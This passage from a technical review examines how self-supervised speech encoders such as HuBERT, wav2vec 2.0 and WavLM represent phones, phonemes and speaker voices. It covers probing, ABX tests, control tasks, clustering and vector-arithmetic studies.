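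A fitted projection can also find separations that would not appear in new data. Sauter and colleagues had only 81 words across their 14 groups, and their robustness check left out one whole group at a time, which doesn't test the projection on unseen words. De Heer Kloots and colleagues fitted their projections on one part of the data and scored them on another. But they also computed their silhouette scores after a supervised projection, so the scores are more like a linear probe's accuracy than a measure of what dominates the vectors.

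Canonical correlation analysis is also a fitted method. It codes each label as a row of zeros with a single 1, then finds the weighted sum of the vector's numbers and the weighted sum of the label's numbers that correlate most strongly across the data. It finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The version that speech researchers use combines the correlations into a score from 0 to 1, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. Pasad and colleagues preferred it to classifiers because a classifier's score depends on many training choices, whereas canonical correlation has an exact solution. It still requires careful sampling. Huo and Dunbar averaged nine fits for each score, using up to 200 examples of each of 39 phonemes. Their peak score of 0.66 for words is a correlation, so it doesn't mean that the layer identifies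 66% of words.

### The ABX test

The ABX test compares three recordings. A and X belong to the same category, B belongs to another, and the encoder passes if X is closer to A than to B. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, trace the test to work by Schatz and colleagues in 2013, which borrowed from experiments in which people match a sample to one of two alternatives. The score is a fraction of triples:

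score = (triples where d(a, x) < d(b, x) + ½ · ties) / all triples

Suppose one speaker has recorded "bag" three times and "beg" twice. There are six ways to choose A and X from the recordings of "bag" and two choices of B, which makes 12 triples. If X is closer to A than to B in nine of them and there is one tie, which counts as half, the score is 9.5/12, or 79%. Guessing gives 50%. Papers usually report the error rate, here 21%.

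Two recordings of "bag" rarely have the same number of frames, so the software aligns them first. Dynamic time warping matches the two sequences of frames in the way that gives the smallest total distance between matched frames, letting one frame match several when one speaker is slower. That total is the distance between the two recordings.

Researchers can also control what else A, B and X share. *Sampling strategies in Siamese Networks for unsupervised speech representation learning* (2018) describes the two standard speaker conditions. Within speakers, one person says all three. Across speakers, one person says A and B and another says X, so neither A nor B shares X's voice. The earlier example of Anna and Ben shows why this matters. Their vectors had a large number for the voice, 10 or −10, and a small one for the vowel, 1 or −1. Adding Ben's "ah" as (−10, −1) gives four vectors, with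 the following scores on each measure.

| Measure | Vowel | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100% | 100% |
| Canonical correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Silhouette, full vectors | −0.49 | 0.99 |
| Silhouette after supervised projection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ABX, any speaker or vowel allowed | 50% | 100% |
| ABX, A and B matched on the other property, X different | 100% | 100% |

The fitted methods find the vowel easily, but the silhouette score for vowels on the full vectors is negative. ABX is at chance for vowels if B can share X's voice when A does not. If A and B have the same voice, they are equally far from X on the large number, so the small number decides every triple. Real vectors are noisier, and variation in the large numbers would often outweigh the small one.

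The test also has to control for neighbouring sounds, which can drastically change a phoneme's spectrum, as *Bigger is not Always Better* (2023) points out. The traditional version therefore compares triphones, sequences of three phones, that differ only in the middle phone, as in "dig" and "dog". A newer version compares the middle phones alone, either with matching neighbours or with any neighbours. In *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification*, Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2024) found that the eleventh layer of base HuBERT had an error rate of 2.98% with matching neighbours and 9.04% with any. They add that, in earlier work, removing the match raised the error rate more than changing speakers or using less clean recordings did. Both of HuBERT's error rates are far below the 50% expected by chance, but the threefold increase shows that the distances between its representations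 depend on context as well as on the phoneme.

Recent studies have extended the test. *MauBERT* (2025) reports triphone and phoneme versions under all of these conditions. *Prosodic ABX* (2026) applies the method to prosodic contrasts, and de Heer Kloots and colleagues use homophones, so that A, B and X are all pronounced the same but only A and X are the same word. The *fastabx* software can also measure how well the same vectors distinguish speakers, holding the phoneme and its neighbours constant. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux did this and found that further training designed to make HuBERT ignore voices made it worse at telling speakers apart, as intended.

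A low ABX error still doesn't show that an encoder has learned phonemes, because "bag" and "beg" also sound different.

### Decodable, prominent or used

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained probes that identified the speaker from a single wav2vec 2.0 frame with 94.5% accuracy and the phone with 70.3%. These percentages cannot be compared directly because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of labels, so the higher speaker accuracy does not show that the vectors mainly encode voices.

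Shen and colleagues propose reversing the probe. Instead of predicting labels from the vector, their encoding probe predicts the vector from a set of labels and acoustic measurements, and records the share of the variation that it fails to explain:

unexplained variance = residual sum of squares / total sum of squares

They then remove one kind of information at a time and see how much the unexplained share rises. For the four vectors of Anna and Ben, leaving out the speaker raises it from 0 to 99%, while leaving out the vowel raises it to only 1%, even though a linear probe decodes both perfectly. The method also helps with correlated properties, because removing one raises the unexplained share only if the others cannot explain the same variation. In real models, the speaker's contribution varied strongly with the training objective and the dataset.

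Neither kind of probe shows whether the network uses the information it detects. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested this with speech recognisers, including large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They trained probes to recognise the speaker's sex, age and accent, then added a fixed vector to every frame at one layer to push recordings from a group with more recognition errors towards a group with fewer. In one test on wav2vec 2.0, the push raised the share of men's recordings that a probe at the next layer classified as female from 8.09% to 99.87%, but the word error rate barely changed, from 36.76% to 36.88%. At the last layer, the probe classified about 40% as female with or without the push.

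A similar shift along the age direction in HuBERT moved 98% of teenagers' recordings into the "forties" class but cut word errors by only 0.44 percentage points. The gap between the two groups was nearly ten points. Bourrel and colleagues re-ran 22 settings, most of them chosen because they looked promising, and no group's error rate fell by as much as 0.7 points in any of them. A single fixed vector is a crude intervention, so the recognisers may still use information about the speaker in some other form. But the experiment is good evidence that a direction may have little effect on the output even when a probe can read it almost perfectly.

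### Baselines and control tasks

A score needs something to beat. The usual comparisons each remove one explanation.

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| MFCCs, or the log-mel band energies they summarise | The spectrum already separates the categories | Whether the encoder adds linguistic categories or just better acoustics |
| Same network with random weights | The architecture passes the information through | Whether training on any kind of sound would do as well |
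| Same network trained on non-speech audio | General knowledge of sound is enough | Whether the gain comes from the acoustics of speech or its categories |
| Random labels | The probe memorises its training labels | Whether the probe relies on a correlated property |
| Unseen speakers | The probe recognises individual voices | Whether the classes also differ in, say, recording quality |

Probes can perform well even on networks with random weights. In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024), probes distinguished English "l" from "r" with 90 to 99% accuracy in trained models and 62 to 71% in untrained ones. An untrained network still transforms sound consistently, so some of the acoustic difference survives. Occasionally, probes do better on the untrained network. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*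 (2024) found that speaker identity was easier to read from random networks than from the late layers of trained wav2vec 2.0. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a study of how neural models represent phonology, concluded that reporting results for random networks is crucial.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with the probe itself. They worked with ELMo, a text model, and the task of giving each word one of 45 grammatical labels. For the control task they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and kept it for every occurrence. If "dog" drew the label for adverbs, it was always an adverb. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Then

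selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe of ELMo scored 97.2% on a grammar task and 71.2% on a control task that tested memorisation. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because this probe was far better at memorising, its grammar score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular remedy, which randomly disables units during training, left the larger probe's selectivity at 4.1.

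Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer had higher probing accuracy than its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 vs. 26.0). This matters for speech research, where much of the debate is about which layers encode which information.

Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are too large, but such probes remain common in speech research. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) uses 200 units and calls this relatively simple. Other studies set tighter limits. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, gave their word probe only a 32-number linear summary of each wav2vec 2.0 vector. Tanibata and colleagues used a 256-unit probe and also ran a linear check. Between HuBERT's iterations, the top three layers improved by 0.13 with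 the 256-unit probe and slightly more, by 0.16, in the linear check.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language because they give each word a single label, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74% accuracy on random labels. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, which contradicted the study's other evidence. The paper suggests that high control accuracy may not come from the probe alone. A probe can look up a word's random label only if the vector identifies the word, so the control score partly measures the representation.

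*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. One way to calculate this is to send the first block of labels uncompressed, which takes log₂ 38, or 5.2 bits, per label for 38 phonemes. The sender then trains a probe on that block, uses its predictions to compress the next block, and repeats. A label to which the probe gave a probability of one half takes one bit. If the categories are easy to find, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the message is short. A probe that has to memorise needs many more examples, so its message is longer even if its final accuracy is just as high. The paper reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, does not require tuning the probe's size.

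Several recent speech studies have adopted the idea of a control task more than the original procedure. One reason may be that speech frames have no exact equivalent of vocabulary words, because no two frames are identical. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) mainly tests whether a probe can detect where words begin. A probe could do fairly well by detecting any change of phone, so the control requires it to distinguish word starts from phone changes inside words. This control tests for a specific shortcut, while random labels test only for memorisation, so the two are worth using together.

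### Cutting out a word

To get a vector for a word or phone, researchers have to cut it out of the recording, and they can do so before or after the encoder runs. With f for the encoder and x for the whole recording, the two methods are

feature slicing: average of f(x)[start : end]

audio slicing: average of f(x[start : end])

In feature slicing, the encoder processes the whole recording and the researcher keeps the vectors between the start and end of a word. These vectors may therefore contain information about neighbouring sounds. In audio slicing, the encoder processes only the clip containing the word, so the surrounding audio cannot affect the vectors.

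The leak can be large in a music encoder. For *Known Music, Unknown Response* (2026), researchers silenced everything after a certain point in three songs and measured how much the encoder's vectors changed for the unaltered audio before it. In the ten seconds before the cut, the vectors changed by 35 to 45% of their length on average. Speech encoders may leak by different amounts, but their vectors can also depend on later audio. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) finds that they represent neighbouring phones in separate sets of directions, depending on each neighbour's position. With feature slicing, the vectors for the "p" of "speak" can therefore also contain information about the "s".

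Choi, Pasad and colleagues found that feature slicing also made all word pairs look about equally similar in HuBERT's large version, whether the pairs were the same word, similar-sounding words or random words. They suspect the shared context is the cause. But earlier work had recovered word identity from vectors made this way, so the vectors contained that information even though the distances between them didn't reflect it.

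Audio slicing has its own drawbacks. It gives the encoder isolated fragments unlike the recordings it trained on and removes context that the encoder normally uses. Very short phones need padding from the surrounding audio, which lets some context back in. Small timing errors also matter. Poli, Chemla and Dupoux found that a widely used ABX program had been making every segment one frame too short. One frame is a large part of a typical consonant or vowel.

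The choice of slicing method can even decide whether an encoder beats its acoustic baseline. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, counted arithmetic on phone vectors as successful when the predicted vector for [b] was closer to real examples of [b] than other phones were, but not as close as two real examples were to each other. On English speech with feature slicing, the arithmetic worked for 94% of combinations using HuBERT's last layer and 19% using MFCCs. With audio slicing, the MFCC figure rose to 67%. On recordings from 95 other languages, audio slicing raised the MFCC figure from 19% to 50%, above HuBERT's 45% with feature slicing. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from scaling each phone's loudness separately rather than across the whole recording. The MFCC vectors were also so alike that the margins were tiny, so they are less useful than they appear from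 the percentage. Even so, using feature slicing for both MFCCs and the encoder can greatly overstate how much the encoder has added.

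## How are speech sounds arranged inside a trained encoder?

Clustering experiments have shown that in HuBERT's upper layers, frames of the same phone mostly lie close together, and that within that region they separate further according to the neighboring sounds. More recently, researchers have added and subtracted vectors, or removed directions from them, to find out how an encoder keeps different kinds of information separate.

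### How well clusters match phones

The three scores that Hsu and colleagues used to compare clusters with phones have names. Phone purity is the share of frames labelled correctly when each cluster takes the name of its most common phone, and cluster purity is the average share of a phone's frames in its largest cluster. The reduction in uncertainty about the phone is called phone-normalised mutual information, or PNMI:

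PNMI = I(phone; cluster) / H(phone)

In 2024, Poli and colleagues divided the vectors from layer 11 of base HuBERT into 500 clusters. Phone purity was 69%, PNMI 67% and cluster purity 9%. HuBERT's MFCC clusters have a phone purity of only about a third.

The 9% cluster purity is low mostly because there are so many clusters. If 40 phones were spread across 500 equal-sized clusters, each containing frames of only one phone, phone purity would be perfect but cluster purity would be only 40/500, or 8%.

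Phone purity also rises with the number of clusters, because smaller clusters are more likely to contain a single phone. In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders* (2026), going from 500 to 10,000 clusters raised phone purity from 29% to 52% for Hindi and from 30% to 47% for Tamil. Cluster purity for Tamil fell from 14% to under 6%. Some of the gain in phone purity is automatic, since a cluster containing one frame is always pure. But speech rebuilt from the cluster labels also became easier to recognise. With few clusters, similar sounds from different languages shared a cluster, and information about the language helped most.

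High phone purity doesn't guarantee a better speech recogniser either. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) compares HuBERT's usual transformer with Mamba, another network design. In most of the models, phone purity peaked in the middle to late layers. One Mamba version had slightly higher peak purity than the transformer but was worse at recognising speech after further training.

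If each cluster corresponded to a phoneme, a speech recogniser given only cluster numbers should need few clusters. Nakamura, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis*, tested this with XLS-R, an encoder trained on many languages. On English audiobooks, the recogniser got 26.0% of characters wrong with 100 clusters, 5.7% with 500 and 3.2% with 2,000. English has about 40 phonemes, so 100 clusters would have been plenty for English alone. The clusters also had to cover recordings in 143 languages, which probably explains some of the errors, but the improvement from 500 to 2,000 clusters suggests that the recogniser uses finer detail than phonemes.

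The clusters also depend on the distance measure, as with Anna and Ben's vowels. Nakamura and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that every direction varied by the same amount, rotated them to find statistically independent components, and then clustered them by cosine similarity. This cut the character error rate from 3.2% to 2.5% for XLS-R but raised it from 1.5% to 1.7% for WavLM, an encoder trained much like HuBERT, with added noise and more varied speech.

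Earlier research studied the sound codes that wav2vec 2.0 learns as training targets. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023), Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues measured how widely each American English phone spreads over the 640 codes. No phone had a code to itself. The average spread was 3.97 bits, about as much uncertainty as a choice among 16 equally common codes. Vowels averaged 4.28 bits and consonants 3.78, which fits the greater variability of vowels across speakers and contexts.

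These codes come from the convolutional layers, before the transformer adds context, so they show how phones group by sound alone. Abdullah and colleagues compared phones by how similar their codes were, and /h/ grouped with the plosives rather than the other fricatives. In English, a /p/, /t/ or /k/ at the start of a stressed syllable ends in a puff of noise much like an /h/.

### Why one phone fills several clusters

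The sound of a phone changes over its duration. A [p] starts with silence while the lips are closed, followed by a burst and often a puff of air, so three successive frames can sound quite different. A 2022 study by Wells and colleagues found that sequences of clusters follow these changes.

Neighbouring sounds also cause a phoneme to be split across clusters. Poli and colleagues repeated the ABX test using each frame's full vector, the centre of its cluster, and its cluster number alone, which treats all 500 clusters as equally far apart. When the three recordings could have any neighbouring sounds, the error rates were 9.0%, 7.3% and 30.0% respectively. The error is high with cluster numbers because two examples of one phoneme in different contexts often fall into different clusters, so they look as different as two unrelated phonemes. Cluster centres keep the error low because clusters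 for the same phoneme lie close together. The error was slightly lower with the centres than with the full vectors, probably because averaging removes some of the detail about context.

Part of that context effect is real variation in pronunciation. In *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2025) examined phonemes with several pronunciations, such as English /t/, which has a puff of air in "tap", none in "stop" and becomes a quick tap of the tongue in "butter". They divided the examples of each phoneme into 32 clusters and measured how much information an example's cluster gives about the types of sound before and after it. Clusters from WavLM and XLS-R gave more information than those from MFCCs or mel spectrograms (the band energies from which MFCCs are computed).

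They also used the clusters to rate the pronunciation of people with dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by weak muscle control. They modelled each phoneme as 32 groups and measured how far a recording fell from all of them. With WavLM features, the ratings correlated with the severity scores at 0.62 on one dataset, against 0.57 for the best classifier that treats each phoneme as a single group. With MFCCs, the 32-group method did far worse than the classifiers, at 0.18 against 0.43. The 32-group method also dropped a step that forces every sound into some phoneme category, so the improvement isn't purely due to allophones.

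Nakamura and colleagues found that directions in WavLM's representations, like its clusters, can separate allophones. Some independent components had [h] at one end and its voiced variant at the other. Other components had the same phone at both ends, so they must reflect distinctions finer than the phone labels. They also mistakenly cite the "th" sounds of "thin" and "than" as allophones. In English these are separate phonemes, since they distinguish "thigh" from "thy".

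### Arithmetic with speech sounds

Clusters show which sounds lie close together, but not whether the differences between them are regular. The voicing arithmetic mentioned earlier tests this. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, used PanPhon, a database that describes each phone by features such as voiced, nasal or made with the lips. They collected every set of four phones in which the first pair differs in exactly the same features as the second, as [b] and [p] differ in the same way as [d] and [t]. This gave 236 sets for English and 468 for a collection of recordings from 95 other languages. The criterion for success, in symbols, is that on average

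cos([b], other phones) < cos([b], [d] − [t] + [p]) < cos([b], other [b]s)

They tested the large versions of three encoders trained only on English. The table gives the share of analogies that succeeded at each encoder's best layer.

| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs, feature slicing | 19% | 19% |
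| MFCCs, audio slicing | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram, feature slicing | 0% | 0% |

About two thirds of the analogies in the other languages involve at least one phone that English lacks, so WavLM's 93% shows that the regularity extends well beyond English sounds. HuBERT's result is less convincing, since MFCCs can match it. WavLM's training included spontaneous speech and HuBERT's did not, but the encoders also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters.

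The success criterion is also lenient. Both [p] and [d] are quite similar to [b], so a vector built from them may lie closer to [b] than a random phone does, even if the encoder has no consistent voicing direction. Researchers have made a similar objection to the word analogy "king − man + woman = queen". Choi and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which checks whether [b] − [p] points in the same direction as [d] − [t]. The encoders beat the spectral baselines here too, but the scores peaked in the middle layers. The sharp rise in HuBERT's and WavLM's last layers disappeared, so it may be an artifact of the first test.

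Choi and colleagues changed the vectors in WavLM's last layer and listened to the result, using a vocoder, a network they trained to turn the vectors back into audio. To get a vector for a feature such as voicing, they subtracted the average vector of phones without the feature from the average vector of phones with it. They then added multiples of this difference to individual phones. Adding a positive multiple of the voicing vector to a [b] made voicing start earlier, and a large multiple made it start while the lips would still be closed. Adding the nasal vector to [b] weakened its burst and introduced a low murmur, as in [m]. Adding the rounding vector to the vowel [i] lowered its formants, as rounding the lips does. English lacks this rounded vowel, which occurs in French *tu*.

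The voicing vector from a single pair such as [b] and [p] matched the vector from all consonants only moderately, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The single-pair vector also reflects other differences between the two sounds, so a consistent voicing direction appears only after averaging over many phones.

### Where the neighbouring sounds go

A frame's vector has to represent the current phone without confusing it with the phones around it. The same team, in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked at how. They took the middle frame of each phone and computed a separate voicing vector for the preceding phone:

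v₋₁ = average of frames after a voiced phone − average of frames after an unvoiced phone

They did the same for the current phone, the next one and those two places away. If an encoder used one voicing direction for all of them, a frame from the vowel in "bat" would show that something nearby was voiced but not whether it came before or after. In WavLM's last layer, the vectors for different positions were nearly at right angles. The team also found less overlap between positions than within them in every layer of all three encoders. The vectors get shorter with distance but are still detectable for phones two places away.

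Right angles alone are weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. The stronger evidence is that the features relate to each other in the same way at each position. For example, the vector for high vowels points away from the vector for low vowels whether the vowel is the current phone or the next one. The encoder seems to repeat one arrangement of sounds for each position.

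The positions also shift at phone boundaries rather than at fixed time intervals. As the recording moves from an unvoiced phone into a voiced one, the match with "the next phone is voiced" drops and the match with "this phone is voiced" rises. The two cross at the boundary marked by human annotators. Since many phone boundaries are abrupt changes in sound, an encoder could find them without having learned a language's phonemes. But it still has to keep the sounds in order. The MFCC and mel baselines cannot do this, as they supported the arithmetic only for the current phone.

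This helps to explain why k-means splits phones by context. It groups whole vectors, and two frames of [a] with different neighbours differ because the neighbours' vectors are added in. This addition also weakens the allophone evidence. Choi and colleagues used feature slicing, so a cluster could reveal a phone's neighbours either because they change how the phone sounds or because the encoder stores their identity alongside it. Audio slicing would separate these explanations better, although some effects of the neighbours remain audible in the phone itself.

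### Voices and phones in different directions

Recordings also contain information about the speaker's voice, and many researchers suspect that encoders represent it in different directions from phonetic information. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested two older kinds of encoder that learn by predicting upcoming audio. They averaged the vectors for each speaker and for each phone, then found the main directions of variation in each set of averages. For the 20 main speaker directions in their largest model, the cosine similarity with the closest phone direction averaged just 0.13.

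They then removed the speaker directions. For each direction v of length 1, the new vector is

z′ = z − (z · v)v

With v = (1, 0), this turns both Anna's "ee", (10, 1), and Ben's "ee", (−10, 1), into (0, 1). In the real encoder, a classifier's error rate for identifying speakers rose from 0.45% to 82%, while the error rate for phones rose only from 25.2% to 25.4%. The ABX error for phones across speakers fell from 4.1% to 3.8%. When the researchers used directions from one group of speakers on another group, the speaker error reached only 66%, so some information about the new voices remained.

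Tang and Goldwater's group extended the comparison to six trained encoders, including HuBERT, in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. Speaker and phone directions were largely separate in all six. An untrained HuBERT also separated them to a fair degree in its last layers, though less than the trained one, so the separation is not due to training alone.

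The most detailed test so far supports weaker conclusions about voices. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) point out that a property found in some directions may also be present in others. They therefore trained classifiers both on the chosen directions and on what was left after removing them. In HuBERT's eleventh layer, the best method found about 40 directions that held most of the phone information and little about the speaker. No method found 40 directions that isolated speaker information in the same way for speakers it had not encountered. Using 1,172 speakers instead of 40 to find the directions helped only slightly.

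Allowing more directions captured voices better, but the set then started to include phone information. Phones were still easy to identify after 500 of the 768 dimensions were removed, so phone information is evidently spread over more directions than any one method needs. This is a problem for claims about "the" phone directions, because ordinary linear classifiers found directions that identified phones very well, but a second classifier could still identify phones from the rest of the vector.

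Distance combines differences along every direction, so finding phone and speaker information in separate directions doesn't tell us which affects distance more. Naowarat and colleagues found that 40 random directions kept a good deal of phone information but little speaker information, so phone information is more prominent in this layer. In *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (2023), a nearest-neighbour analysis also showed that examples grouped more strongly by phone than by speaker in all six encoders. HuBERT's grouping by speaker was strongest in its early layers, and its grouping by phone was strongest in its late ones. So in HuBERT's upper layers, a phone splits into clusters more because of neighbouring sounds than because of the speaker's voice.

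### A feature system or a model of the mouth?

Linguists describe phonemes as bundles of features because sound patterns often apply to every phoneme with a given feature. The English plural, for instance, is [s] after the unvoiced "t" of "cats" and [z] after the voiced "g" of "dogs". An encoder that represents the voicing of [b], [d] and [z] with a single direction has something that looks like such a feature. It was trained without a list of features, so one could conclude that it learned part of phonology.

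But voicing also has a consistent acoustic effect, because vibrating vocal folds add low-frequency energy whichever consonant the speaker is producing. Similarly, rounding the lips lengthens the front of the vocal tract and lowers the formants of any vowel. A network that represented sounds accurately would benefit from encoding these regular effects even if it did not represent which sounds distinguish words, and the simplest way to encode them may be to use a consistent direction in its representation space for each.

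Encoders hold a good deal of information about how the mouth moves. In *How Bilingual Are SSL Speech Models?*, Pollio San Pedro, Kinnunen and colleagues (2026) used recordings of Finnish and Russian speakers with sensors on their tongues and lips. Linear probes predicted the sensors' movements with a correlation of about 0.69 from the best multilingual encoders and 0.64 from an English wav2vec 2.0. About five minutes of paired speech and sensor data were enough to train a probe. The modest gap between the encoders suggests that much of this information does not depend on being trained on the speaker's language.

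Two of Choi and colleagues' results also fit the acoustic explanation better. First, scaling a vector changes the sound gradually, whereas a phonological feature is usually either present or absent. Second, the rounding vector reflects how rounding sounds in each set of recordings. Rounded and unrounded vowels differ mostly in the second and third formants in the English data, and in the first and second in the other languages. The effect of scaling the vector followed the same pattern. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the vectors capture a phonological class or just a consistent phonetic difference.

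The spectral baselines rule out the simplest explanation, that the encoder merely copies a regularity already present in an average spectrum, but they don't resolve this. WavLM beats even the improved MFCC scores by a wide margin, especially outside English. Using MFCC vectors to change the resynthesised speech also failed almost completely, although that result depends partly on the vocoder.

However, these baselines are weak descriptions of sound. In the study of neighbouring phones, each MFCC frame covered 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at HuBERT's sampling rate, about twice the length of an average phone. The MFCCs also left out the rates of change that usually accompany them. Such a blurred description would largely miss timing, one of the main differences between [b] and [p]. The baselines therefore cannot rule out a rich acoustic model that follows changes over time and uses context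 but has no phonological categories. An encoder trained on non-speech audio would be a tougher comparison, and phonemes that share a pronunciation offer a more direct test.

For now, the regular directions are good evidence that encoders represent phonetic features, the physical differences between speech sounds. They are much weaker evidence that encoders represent phonological features, because the feature system used in the test describes those same physical differences.

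### What phoneme labels change

If HuBERT's clusters are phones in context, training on phoneme labels should merge the clusters that belong to the same phoneme. Poli and colleagues added one layer to base HuBERT and trained the whole network to label every frame of transcribed English speech as one of 40 phonemes. The "l" of "lean" and the "l" of "milk" get the same label, even though their neighbouring sounds differ. The table shows ABX error rates for phonemes with any neighbours, before and after training on 100 hours of labelled speech.

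| What represents each frame | Original HuBERT, layer 11 | After training, layer 12 | After training, new phoneme layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 9.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Centre of its cluster | 7.3% | 2.8% | not applicable |
| Cluster or phoneme number alone | 30.0% | 26.9% | 5.4% |

The full vectors became far less dependent on context. The clusters also matched phonemes better, with phone purity rising from 69% to 86% and PNMI from 67% to 85%. Suppressing differences between voices reduces context dependence much less. ContentVec, which was designed to suppress them, still had an error rate of 6.9%.

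The cluster numbers alone hardly improved, however. With 500 clusters for 40 phonemes, k-means has to split each phoneme, and it still did so mostly by neighbouring sounds. Only the new layer, which has one output per phoneme, gave numbers that worked in any context. Layer 12 therefore still contained information about context, but that information no longer had much influence on the distances.

Ten minutes of labelled speech were enough to cut the full-vector error to 2.4%. At 65 milliseconds per phone, ten minutes contain at most about 9,000 phones, or some 230 examples per phoneme. These can cover only a fraction of the possible combinations of neighbouring sounds, so the network must already have represented each phoneme in much the same way across contexts. Training on the labels probably reduced the weight it gave to everything else, which fits the finding that neighbouring sounds occupy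 directions of their own. Training to recognise phones also improved two versions of a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 at the [b] = [d] − [t] + [p] arithmetic in nearly every layer, which supports the same conclusion.

Before this extra training, HuBERT's units resemble the context-dependent phone units of older speech recognisers more than they resemble phonemes. Poli and colleagues trained small language models on each kind of unit and tested whether they gave real words a higher probability than invented ones. For words that occur in the training recordings, the model using the original clusters chose correctly 71% of the time, compared with 85% for the one using the new phoneme layer and 95% for one trained on correct phoneme transcripts. But when the researchers turned the units back into audio, a speech recogniser got 6.0% of words wrong with the phoneme layer and 4.1% with the original clusters.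 The original clusters keep contextual detail that makes them poor phonemes but helps to reproduce how the words sounded.

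## Do the encoders learn the phonemes of the language they hear?

HuBERT's clusters look more like phones in context than like phonemes, but k-means clustering only picks up what dominates the distances between vectors. Phoneme categories could still be present in directions that have little effect on those distances. To find them, researchers need sounds whose acoustics suggest the wrong phoneme, such as the "p" in "speak", which sounds much like a "b".

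### The "p" of "speak"

Martin and colleagues used this example in 2023 to test the base version of HuBERT. Their recordings came from a database of 26,793 English words and 9,592 invented ones, all spoken in isolation by one person. They ran each recording through the model, averaged the vectors over the consonant, and trained two linear probes that group the same consonants differently.

| Consonant | Group for the phonetic probe | Group for the phonemic probe |
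|---|---|---|
| "p" of "peak" | Aspirated | /p/ |
| "p" of "speak" | Unaspirated | /p/ |
| "b" of "beak" | Unaspirated | /b/ |

They did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/, and averaged the results.

The phonemic probe could succeed even if the encoder had not learned phonemes. "Peak" has a puff of air, "speak" has an [s] before the "p", and "beak" has neither, so the probe could identify /p/ by detecting either a puff or an [s]. Because the vector for the "p" can carry traces of the [s], Martin and colleagues added a third class to both tasks, containing other sounds that come between an [s] and a vowel, such as the "n" in "snow". A probe that relied on the [s] alone would misclassify these as /p/.

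The study compared HuBERT trained on English audiobooks with two control networks of the same design, one trained on non-speech audio and one with random weights. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the full vectors, both trained networks scored close to 1 on both tasks in the transformer layers, even though one was trained without speech. The random network did far worse but better than guessing.

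Scores that close to the maximum can hide differences, so Martin and colleagues reduced each layer's vectors to the few directions along which they varied most. They chose the number of directions, d, with four control tasks. A representation of speech sounds should make it easy to tell consonants from vowels and stressed vowels from unstressed ones. It should not reveal whether the sound four places earlier, or four places later, is a consonant or a vowel. The researchers picked the d that maximised

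S(d) = Σ over layers (P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the scores on the tasks the probe should pass and N₁ and N₂ the scores on those it should fail. This left 16 directions for the speech-trained and random networks and 8 for the non-speech one.

On the reduced vectors, speech-trained HuBERT outperformed both controls. Its phonemic probe also outperformed its phonetic one around the end of the convolutional layers and the start of the transformer. In later layers, the phonetic probe improved relative to the phonemic one, perhaps because phonetic detail helps predict masked 20-millisecond frames. Martin and colleagues concluded that HuBERT has a small set of directions for "abstract phonological distinctions".

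Martin and colleagues had doubts about their own test, however, because the non-speech and random networks also did better on the phonemic task than on the phonetic one, and neither could have learned which sounds distinguish English words. In these recordings, then, the phonemic grouping must be easier to find from sound alone, the reverse of what the design assumed. They suspect the speaker's pronunciation is the cause. If this person's "b" in "beak" differed in timing from the "p" in "speak", the two sounds were not alike, and the conflict between sound and category was weaker than intended. They suggest repeating the test with many speakers.

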